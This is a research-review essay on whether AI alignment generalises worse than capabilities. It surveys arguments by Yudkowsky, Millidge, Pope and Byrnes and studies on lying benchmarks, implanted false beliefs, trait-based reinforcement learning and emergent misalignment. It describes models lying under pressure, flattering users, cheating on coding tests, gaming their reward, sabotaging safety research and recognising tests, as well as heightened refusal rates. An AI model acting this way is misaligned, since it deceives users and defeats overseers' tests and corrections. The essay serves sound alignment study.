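Training fails to settle many beliefs too. Suppose snow closes a certain mountain road from November, and a delivery firm trains a system only on summer routes. A world model that represents the road as open all year makes the same predictions about every training route as one that represents the closure. The loss is the same for both, so the system may well acquire the false one. If goals generalise badly just because several of them fit the training, the same should be true of beliefs.

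The essay *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, from the company Goodfire AI, suggests that a system can keep discovering its errors after training ends, as the firm's system will when the first van turns back in the snow. Its example is a model that has picked up the rule that problems involving logarithms nearly always have answers starting with 2. When the model later designs a simulation of a suspension bridge in a storm, the results make no sense. It traces the fault to a logarithm, ignores its hunch and recalculates. The model does this without supervision because the hunch was interfering with something it was trying to do.

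The essay contrasts this with a model whose developers tried to teach it to be nice, but whose raters sometimes rewarded flattery. The model now values seeming nice and also making people psychologically dependent on it. If it notices the second desire, it may decide to get rid of it, but it would judge by its other desires, and could equally decide to give up being nice. It can learn from a bridge collapse that its arithmetic was wrong, but a user's dependence doesn't show it that its desire was wrong, because dependence is what it wanted.

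This is a better defence of the asymmetry than anything in the five steps, though it has limits. A system corrects a false belief only if the error causes trouble that it can notice and trace to the belief. If no van ever takes the mountain road in winter, the system may believe for ever that the road is open. Corrections also have to last. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, pointed out that when the AI models then available to the public found an idea to be wrong, they could keep the correction only within the text they were working on, unless developers trained them further.

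Byrnes also considers a cynic's objection that people have made little progress in moral philosophy, economics and other fields where nobody can check ideas the way a program checks for checkmate. He thinks this is exaggerated but partly true. People can also judge ideas by how plausible they are and how well they fit with what is already known, and mathematicians built their subject this way before software could check proofs. Consistency narrows down final goals much less, though. So the asymmetry between beliefs and goals should be greatest for beliefs that a system can easily test, such as whether its code runs, and smaller for beliefs that are harder to test, such as what would prevent a recession.

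### Goals that training does test

Training does affect goals, and step 4 does not imply otherwise. Developers score a system's conduct as well as its predictions. If half of the training examples reward honest and helpful behaviour, a system that wants to insult people will have a high loss, just as one that thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will. In this sense, training counteracts whatever the developers choose to penalise.

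The feedback can also become more precise as the system improves. A system that has learned never to lie might tell a violent man where his wife is hiding. Its trainers would penalise this, and it would learn an exception. So training can push a system to complete a half-learned goal, as long as someone keeps providing the feedback. The AI that likes carbon would come to prefer diamonds if its trainers rewarded it for diamonds and not for soot.

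But trainers can penalise a goal only when it leads to behaviour they dislike. The cleaning robot from earlier might have any of three final goals. Suppose that during training it can't reach its camera, and its owner inspects the floor every evening. Later it gets a longer arm, and the owner goes away for a month.

| Final goal | What it does in training | What it does later |
|---|---|---|
| That the floor is clean | Sweeps every day | Sweeps every day |
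| That the camera shows a clean floor | Sweeps every day | Covers the lens |
| That the owner approves | Sweeps every day | Sweeps just before the owner returns |

The training rules out a robot that wants the floor to be dirty, but not the second or third robot. The developers could rule out both by including a longer arm and a long absence in the training. But a fourth goal might still fit, such as keeping the floor clean unless a visitor offers the robot something it wants more. Nobody can test every situation, and Yudkowsky stresses that developers can't safely test the most important one, in which a system really could overpower them.

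*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that training may actively select against the intended goal, rather than just failing to single it out. Suppose raters prefer flattery to honesty in 4 cases out of 100. A system that is always honest will then get the better rating in 96 cases, while one that wants high ratings can get it in all 100. A system that cared about doing good might also lose marks by taking time to consider whether it should be working on ten million calculus problems at all. MIRI's edition of Yudkowsky's list similarly says that raters make systematic errors, so a system that learns to satisfy them perfectly will have learned the errors too.

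If this is right, the asymmetry claim needs rewording. Training does push final goals towards particular content, namely whatever scores best, but this may differ from what the developers intended. Developers' mistakes do less harm to capabilities than to goals. In the essay's example, someone means to train a model on weather data but accidentally gives it the Spanish Wikipedia. The model will be worse at reciting the weather than she hoped, but it will still know more than before. Even learning to deceive a supervisor can make a system cleverer.

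The trainers' corrections stop when training stops. Users may still complain, and the developers may threaten to replace a system that misbehaves. This gives the system reasons to behave well where people can see it, but it can do that without adopting their goals. A system whose goal was to value whatever its trainers meant it to value would treat complaints as evidence that it had gone wrong. But the trainers would first have to give it that goal, and training that fails to distinguish between other goals may fail with this one too.

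### Knowing what people value and wanting it

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, reaches the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky. Developers train reward models to judge a system's outputs, then use them to train the system itself. These reward models are often small additions to a large language model, and developers put relatively little effort into training them. Millidge takes this as evidence that judging outcomes is much easier than bringing them about. People talk about their values all the time, so a model that learns from text learns to understand those values with almost no extra effort.

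He finds the same pattern elsewhere. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it. He also thinks uncertainty matters less for values. A system that isn't sure whether an outcome would be good can assume it would be bad and will usually do fine, but a system that isn't sure how to build a bridge won't get it built by assuming the worst. Byrnes illustrates the position with super-plagues. He has no idea how to make one, but he is against making them, so his values already cover something far beyond his abilities.

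These are good reasons to expect capable systems to *know* what people value, but not to expect them to have it as a final goal. A confidence trickster may understand better than anyone how much a widow values her late husband's good name, and use this to get her savings. His understanding is part of his world model, and the pressure towards accuracy explains it. Soares therefore said in advance that correct answers to moral questions would not reassure him. He notes that chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this doesn't make a cleverer chimpanzee any more likely to give up its hunger drive once it understands that evolution favoured eating because it aided reproduction.

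Millidge's argument also applies to goals. Some systems plan by predicting what each action would lead to and then scoring the results with a separate component. Millidge thinks it is trivial to get such a system to plan for a given set of values. If the scoring component draws on an accurate understanding of what people value, the pressure that improves the system's understanding will also improve what it aims for. At the least, an accurate world model gives developers something they can use to define the goal.

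Working out how to do the pointing is harder. Many systems mix explicit planning with habits built in by training, and Millidge says he doesn't completely understand how to instil values in such systems. He also accepts that a powerful system searching for outputs that its reward model scores highly may find ones that exploit the model's mistakes. For example, a reward model could score nearly every ordinary letter of condolence correctly and still give its highest score to a page of gibberish. His argument therefore removes one obstacle to alignment, ignorance of human values, but doesn't show that training will turn knowledge of those values into a goal.

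### What human evolution is evidence for

Yudkowsky and Soares both support their argument with an example from evolution. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet people want food, sex and friendship for their own sake, and they invented contraception. But their abilities kept working in new surroundings. People reached the Moon, although selection had never favoured anyone for building rockets.

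Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that both halves of this story have causes that are missing from AI development. Earlier animals passed on their genes, but nearly everything they had learned was lost when they died. Pope attributes the sudden growth in human abilities to people becoming able to teach their children, which let some of this learning survive. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Even if only one part in ten thousand of this learning survived, Pope calculates, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. He sees no reason to expect a similar leap in AI, because developers don't leave a resource of that size unused.

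Pope also denies that modern people are like a system that behaved well in training and changed once in use. Today's children did not learn their tastes on the savannah. Each child's brain learns from its own rewards and experiences, so a child who loves ice cream learned to love it by eating it. In Pope's terms, our ancestors and modern people are two different training runs, so their different tastes aren't surprising.

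Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that Pope sets too strict a standard. If we could never learn from a case whose mechanism we understood and which differed from AI, we would have to reject most arguments from comparable cases. Evolution is still an example of a process that selected for one result over a very long time and produced minds that wanted other things. Pope's objections do more to weaken any estimate of how likely this is with AI. But none of the main argument's five steps mentions evolution, so the argument could still hold without the example.

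Pope's case for optimism is that alignment methods have kept working as AI has improved. He lists eight such methods and eleven recent technical advances, and doesn't expect any of the advances to stop any of the methods from working. This is mostly a forecast, and he recommends testing it. It also concerns improvements that human researchers made one at a time, with a chance to fix whatever each one disrupted. He thinks it is riskier for AIs to keep refining their own training data, because AIs get their values mainly from data.

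Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training and offers a story as a better one. A minor goddess called Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to pass on their genes. She gives them brains that learn and drives that suit the Africa of the time, such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to pain. She tests a few groups, is satisfied, and leaves. When she returns today, people are drinking cola, exploring imaginary landscapes indoors and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Ev resembles an AI developer much more than natural selection does, since she chooses what to reward and leaves the rest to learning.

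Byrnes writes that Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace would say Ev should be fairly pleased, because people still have children and may one day settle other planets. He replies that it depends on what she wanted. If people replaced their DNA with a more durable molecule, she might be delighted or horrified, and either reaction would be consistent with how she designed them. Her goals are therefore as hard to infer from her conduct as an AI's would be.

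Byrnes traces much of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. People who expect alignment to generalise often imagine a person judging each new idea as the AI produces it. Those who expect it to fail imagine an AI that works alone for years, thinking of ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. Such an AI would keep creating situations that nobody had judged in advance. The optimists can answer that its good motives would last, or that developers have tools Ev lacked, such as ways of inspecting a system's internal states. Byrnes finds neither answer convincing and leans towards pessimism, though he says he is unsure.

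### From possible goals to harmful ones

People sometimes conflate three conclusions: that an intelligent system could have almost any final goal, that training doesn't fully determine its goals, and that its goals will probably be harmful. The first is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which doesn't depend on how training works.

To conclude that training leaves goals underdetermined, we need steps 3 and 4, that several goals would produce the same scored behaviour and that the scoring doesn't distinguish between them. The cleaning robot example makes this plausible. But we can't yet say which goal the robot will have, or even that it will probably have the wrong one. Infinitely many curves pass through five points on a graph, but if the points lie in a straight line, nearly everyone asked to join them will draw the line. Training likewise tends to find some solutions before others. So even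 if a thousand goals fit the training and the developers intended only one, the chance of getting that one needn't be one in a thousand.

Showing that the wrong goal is *likely* therefore requires some account of which goals training tends to find. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* suggests that a tendency towards simple solutions probably helps with beliefs, because the world is in a sense simple. The essay suggests that it may help less with goals, because the simplest system that gets the best score usually won't have the goal the developers intended. The strength of this effect depends on how often pursuing the intended goal would lower the score, and the essay gives no estimate.

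Even a system with the wrong goal may be harmless. A robot that wants its owner's approval will let the dust build up for a month, which is annoying but not catastrophic. MIRI's preface relies on instrumental convergence to get from wrong goals to dangerous ones. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would have reason to harm people even if it didn't hate them, because it could use the atoms in their bodies and would want to stop them from interfering. This argument is persuasive if the goal has no upper limit and the system is powerful enough to get away with harming them. It is less persuasive for a system that wants only a thousand paperclips, or one that also strongly dislikes breaking its promises.

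Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AI that carried out some enormous engineering task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. So his pessimism requires that an AI's goals differ from the intended ones in a way that would lead it to kill on that scale, not just that they differ in some respect.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs develop alien drives that mostly, but not entirely, coincide with being helpful. How human-like an aligned AI needs to be is a separate question, and Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, gave a talk about human-likeness in alignment in December 2025. An alien drive need not be dangerous. A system might care about symmetrical spreadsheets for reasons nobody can understand and still follow its instructions whenever it could do serious damage. Safety depends on how it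 would behave on those occasions. Its strangeness is some evidence about that, because people find it harder to predict a mind unlike their own, but a desire for power, though very human, would be much worse than a passion for spreadsheets.

### Causes and constitutive aims

Yudkowsky, Soares, Millidge, Pope, Byrnes and *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* disagree about a great deal, but they all argue about causes: which errors raise the loss, what raters reward, which skills are useful for many tasks and what a system can find out for itself. None of them bases the asymmetry on the idea that belief by its nature aims at truth, and their arguments don't depend on whether an AI's states count as beliefs.

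Of these, *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* comes closest to the philosophers' claim when it says that an AI's values, unlike its capabilities, have no outside point of reference. This sounds like Hume's view that a passion copies nothing and so cannot be false, but the essay uses it to explain why a system with the wrong values gets no signal that anything is wrong. An outside standard alone would not provide that signal, because the flattering model's bridges would stand up just as well even if moral truths made its goal mistaken.

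A goal also doesn't need a standard of its own for training to correct it. If developers could read a system's final goals directly and penalise every departure from what they wanted, they could correct its goals as thoroughly as its predictions, even if Hume was right that no goal can be false.

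## Evidence on accuracy and goals in trained AI systems

Researchers have no reliable way to read a model's final goals, and only rough ways to read its beliefs, so most of the evidence comes from what models write and do. Because the same behaviour can have several causes, an experiment on the asymmetry has to measure accuracy and goals separately. Suppose a model tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. The model has a false belief only if it represents the mushroom as safe. It may instead represent the mushroom as poisonous but say the opposite because the user was plainly hoping to eat it, or it may have no definite view and have guessed.

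A model's statements about its goals are no better as evidence, since a model that claims to want to help people may be repeating a phrase that its trainers rewarded. Helpful behaviour in training is also weak evidence, because the cleaning robots with the wrong goals also swept the floor every day. Behaviour in unfamiliar situations is more informative, especially if the intended goal and other possible goals would lead the model to act differently.

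### Conditions for ascribing beliefs to a model

Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive the money and may not want it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend looking inside the model. Researchers do this with a probe, a small separate program that takes the numbers a model computes while processing a sentence (its activations) and tries to classify the sentence as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for counting the state that a probe finds as belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

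- **Accuracy:** the state is mostly right about settled questions that the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it gives matching verdicts on rewordings and logical combinations of the same sentences.
- **Uniformity:** researchers can read it in the same way whether the subject is cities or numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it in working out what to write.

Accuracy isn't enough by itself. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann re-examined a method whose probes had been over 80 per cent accurate on a set of common facts. The set had no negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added some, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, which is about chance. The probes had apparently detected some other feature that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Coherence isn't enough either, because the sentences most Westerners believe could be about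 as consistent as the true ones.

Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by altering the state and seeing whether the model's answers get worse. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. If reversing its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" makes it recommend a newspaper instead, it was probably using that state. But this test doesn't reveal what the model is trying to achieve because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, true beliefs would help both a model trying to deceive people and one trying to tell the truth.

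### Lying and being wrong

Developers have often presented tests of factual knowledge as tests of honesty, so a model that learned more facts seemed to become more honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure accuracy and honesty separately in *The MASK Benchmark*. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a question with a known answer, such as what the US poverty rate was in 2020. They ask the model about it neutrally three times and count its answer as a belief only if it is consistent. Then they give the model a reason to state something false. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in the benchmark. In one, the model privately receives facts and encouragement to tell the user a different story. The model counts as lying if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and as inaccurate if its belief is false. Evasive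 answers don't count as lies.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. None was openly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases, and among ten well-known models the rate of lying ranged from 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

The asymmetry claim would predict this result, which is especially useful because it concerns knowledge and conduct in the same models. But a lie under pressure is weak evidence about final goals. A model that puts a false figure in a press release may only be doing what it infers the user wants, which developers train models to do. Ren and colleagues attribute high honesty scores more to design decisions and fine-tuning than to scale. The models date from early 2025 or before, and since developers can train for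 honesty, the negative correlation may not hold for later ones.

Ren and colleagues also infer a model's beliefs from its answers rather than its activations, so a model that had learned to give the same false answer whenever it was asked neutrally would count as sincerely mistaken. They do report that models acknowledged their lies when asked, which is some evidence that the neutral answers were sincere.

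### Guesses, confidence and flattery

Some false statements come from guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. By the MASK benchmark's standard, the model had no belief about his birthday, because its answers were inconsistent. It may well have assigned each date a low probability, which would have been reasonable, and then stated one anyway.

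Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to both stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. They prove that its rate of false outputs must be at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid, assuming it is well calibrated and wrong answers far outnumber right ones. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70 per cent of the days when she gives rain a 70 per cent chance. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

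Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.2 in its best guess. If a right answer earns 1 point and both wrong answers and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing has an expected score of 0.2 and admitting ignorance scores 0. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and subtracting *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points and the same guess has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2. The *Nature* version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), still traces unwarranted guessing to both next-word prediction and scoring for accuracy.

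A test that rewards guessing pushes a model towards false statements without necessarily making its beliefs less accurate. Other errors come from a lack of ability and tend to disappear as models improve. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly found two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", whereas DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spells out the word and finds one. But Ren and colleagues report that scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, at first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated more of the false things people write. Scores rose again with still larger models, which may have been better at telling which writers to trust.

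Training on human ratings can distort the confidence a model expresses. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. One likely cause, according to the review *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), is that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. But a model that expresses too much confidence might still have a good internal estimate. Another review, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), cites evidence that models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, and that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The GPT-4 measurements cover only the probabilities of its answers, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning damaged the model's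 knowledge or only how it reports that knowledge.

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, raises the same difficulty. The second review notes that raters prefer responses that agree with them. If a model agrees with a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may be flattering her. It would support this if the model answered "Canberra" in a neutral conversation. On a harder subject, though, the model might take her opinion as evidence and change its estimate for the rest of the conversation. For this reason, Ren and colleagues left out prompts that cite new evidence. A test that only counts how often a model changes its answer can't distinguish flattery from persuasion. If the model is flattering the user, that supports the claim that training pushes conduct towards whatever raters reward, but it isn't a case in which training made beliefs less accurate.

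### False beliefs that researchers implant

Researchers can come closer to producing a false belief by training a model on documents that assume a falsehood. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this with 24 falsehoods of varying plausibility, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each one, they had a language model write articles, textbook passages and other texts that treated the falsehood as true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this method with telling the model the falsehood in a persuasive prompt.

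The trained models applied what they had read to other tasks. The model with the false belief about cakes used the higher temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. The researchers also tested whether such beliefs affected estimates several steps away, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, and found that they often did. The trained models usually kept the implanted belief when the researchers warned them in a prompt that their recent training had taught them something false and asked them to reason from first principles. They usually kept it through a debate with another model, too. Models that had only received a persuasive prompt also used the falsehood in their work, but often gave it up when challenged.

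Thinking for longer hardly helped. In one transcript, a model notes that 350°F is the common advice and still settles on 450°F.

Falsehoods that contradict basic knowledge were less stable. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Its answers fail the coherence condition, so it is unclear whether the model believes the law.

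Slocum and colleagues also tested models' activations with ordinary truth probes, which classified most implanted falsehoods as true and the corresponding facts as false. The probes did this even for models that had only received a prompt, whose apparent beliefs did not persist under pressure, so a probe result alone isn't enough to establish belief. In a stricter test on a smaller model, probes trained specifically to find implanted falsehoods detected most of them but missed the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues add that a probe may detect an implanted claim even if the model doesn't disbelieve it, because the synthetic documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary text.

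These are better candidates for false beliefs than anything in the MASK benchmark. They show that this kind of training pushes a model to match the text, so a model can acquire a false belief by learning well. But the researchers chose the falsehoods, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces false beliefs. The trouble with the inverse cube law suggests that a model's other knowledge partly protects it, though not against a plausible error about cakes. In the main tests of the cake belief, the model never sees a burnt cake that might correct it.

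Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained it on documents about false claims, with the relevant claim in the tag before each document, and then tested it with new claims. Before this training, the model treated the new claim as its own knowledge in 9 per cent of its responses to simple questions. This rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. The beliefs held up less well when challenged than beliefs produced by training a model on a single false claim.

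Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believes the claim. They also trained the model to behave as usual when the tag is empty, so the supposed belief lasts only while the claim is in the prompt. In this respect it is more like the mathematician's assumption that there is a largest prime. However, tagged falsehoods produced many signs of words such as "false" and "wrong" in the original model's activations, but not in the trained model's. In a further stage, the researchers rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning where it came from. This made it pass more of the tests, but they warn that it also made the tests less trustworthy, since the model may have learned to hide its source without coming to believe the claim.

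### Reading about good conduct and being rewarded for it

If training on documents about cakes can change a model's beliefs, training on documents about well-behaved AIs might change its goals. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of this on a model similar to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. After pretraining, one copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing the aligned action, another was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing the misaligned one, and a third skipped this stage. All three then had the same further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

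On multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in the training documents, the copies scored in the expected order. The differences were smaller on textbook questions, which were slightly less similar to the documents. The first two copies scored about the same on five of the seven conversation tests. On the other two, the copy trained on documents about good conduct was less likely to blackmail, but the copy trained on documents about misconduct scored better on concern for human well-being. When the three copies worked as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

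The models applied their beliefs about cakes to bakery budgets, while lessons about good conduct had less effect in situations even slightly different from those in the documents. This looks like the asymmetry, but the two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. OpenAI's models had a long course of reinforcement learning after reading their documents, unlike those of Slocum and colleagues. OpenAI's documents may also have taught the models what AIs do without giving them any reason to do it, just as a person can read crime novels without wanting to commit crimes. OpenAI adds that the models may not have read enough of the documents. OpenAI's experiment supports Soares's point that knowing about good conduct isn't the same as having it as a goal, but only for one kind of document and one model.

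Rewarding good conduct worked much better. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, also at OpenAI, described 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and used the descriptions to generate difficult conversations in 12 fields, including medicine and law. They replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning with these conversations, rewarded responses that showed the traits, and compared the result with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests built independently by other researchers or teams, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Statistically significant differences favoured the new model on 30 tests and the comparison model on 3. The new model's score on the MASK benchmark also rose.

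In another run, the researchers used only conversations about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests that had nothing to do with health. In one of these, it received coding problems it could pass only by cheating, and its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. When the researchers kept the original mixture of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, they found no significant improvement. The improvement therefore seems to have come from rewarding the traits rather than from the subject matter of the conversations.

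Training a model to be honest about medicine apparently made it cheat less at programming. If that result holds up, conduct generalises more regularly than Yudkowsky suggests when he argues that skills support one another in a way that goals don't.

Part of the effect may have other explanations. The trained model refused 24 per cent of requests on the alignment tests, against 13 per cent for the comparison model, but it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases in which neither model refused. It might also have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. On the 16 tests drawn from real users' conversations, it improved on 14, but by only 3.6 points on average. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that this doesn't rule out some awareness of being tested. No test put the model in the situation that worries Yudkowsky most, where it really could overpower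 people.

### When narrow misconduct spreads

The OpenAI team had set out to reverse an earlier finding. In 2025, Betley and others reported that training a model on one narrow kind of misconduct, such as writing insecure code, also changes its behaviour on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Other groups have since found the same pattern. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, MacDiarmid and others found that models that had read about ways to cheat on their training tasks learned to cheat when they had the opportunity. At about the same point in training, they also began trying to sabotage safety research.

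Jagadeesh and colleagues produced the effect themselves by training models to give bad medical advice. One model had not yet had any reinforcement learning, and the other had been through the training in beneficial traits. Both got worse, by the following amounts on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Test | Model without reinforcement learning | Model with trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
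| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The first model's behavior got worse as much outside medicine as within it. The second gave nearly as much bad medical advice, but its behavior outside medicine changed much less. The traits in particular may not explain this difference, because a long course of any reinforcement learning might make a model's habits harder to change. A fairer comparison would have used a model with the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning.

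Several researchers explain the effect by the characters that a model learns to imitate from human writing. On this view, later training selects one of them, and rewarding bad advice selects a malicious one. Wang and others found directions in a model's activations that correspond to such characters, and they could make the model behave worse by shifting its activations along those directions. If this explanation is right, honesty about medicine and honesty about code occur together in the model because they tend to occur together in the people described in its training text. We also couldn't expect the same pattern in a system that hadn't learned from human writing.

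Emergent misalignment is evidence against the idea that goals generalise haphazardly, but not against the asymmetry claim, since rewarded conduct spreads in much the same way whether it is good or bad. Jagadeesh and colleagues warn that the methods for entrenching a good persona could also entrench an undesirable one. With beliefs, it mattered more whether trainers were instilling a truth or a falsehood, since the models' other knowledge made them somewhat resistant to an inverse cube law of gravity.

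Mazeika and others reported in 2025 that the preferences of language models become more coherent as the models get larger. This would be a regular effect of scale on something like goals, and it fits Omohundro's expectation that capable systems will remove inconsistencies. But coherence doesn't limit what an agent wants, so we can't infer from the finding whether scale favours particular goals, unless larger models also converge on the same preferences. Even if they did, the cause might be that they were trained on the same text and in similar ways.

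### Training for capability alone

Developers trained nearly all of these models towards conduct the developers had chosen. Evidence from them can show whether that conduct spreads and how long it lasts, but not what pressure towards capability would do without such training.

The three model copies in OpenAI's study of documents come closest to a test of the asymmetry claim, because their further training rewarded success at mathematics, coding and reasoning and included no safety training. As this reinforcement learning went on, their alignment scores rose on every conversation test except the one about blackmail. This training had a larger effect than the documents did. On the face of it, the result counts against the claim, since training for competence seems to have improved conduct.

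But the copies had already learned from a great deal of human writing about how people ought to behave, and they may simply have become better at applying it. They may also have become better at recognising what a test was measuring, which OpenAI did not control for. The improvement wasn't consistent, since two copies' scores on the multiple-choice questions stayed level or fell slightly, and the results for agents were mixed. MacDiarmid and others found that conduct got worse when the training tasks allowed cheating, so the effect of capability training on conduct may depend on whether the tasks reward cheating. A clean test would require a system that had learned to perform a wide range of tasks without learning from people's descriptions of good and bad conduct, which rules out language models trained on ordinary human writing.
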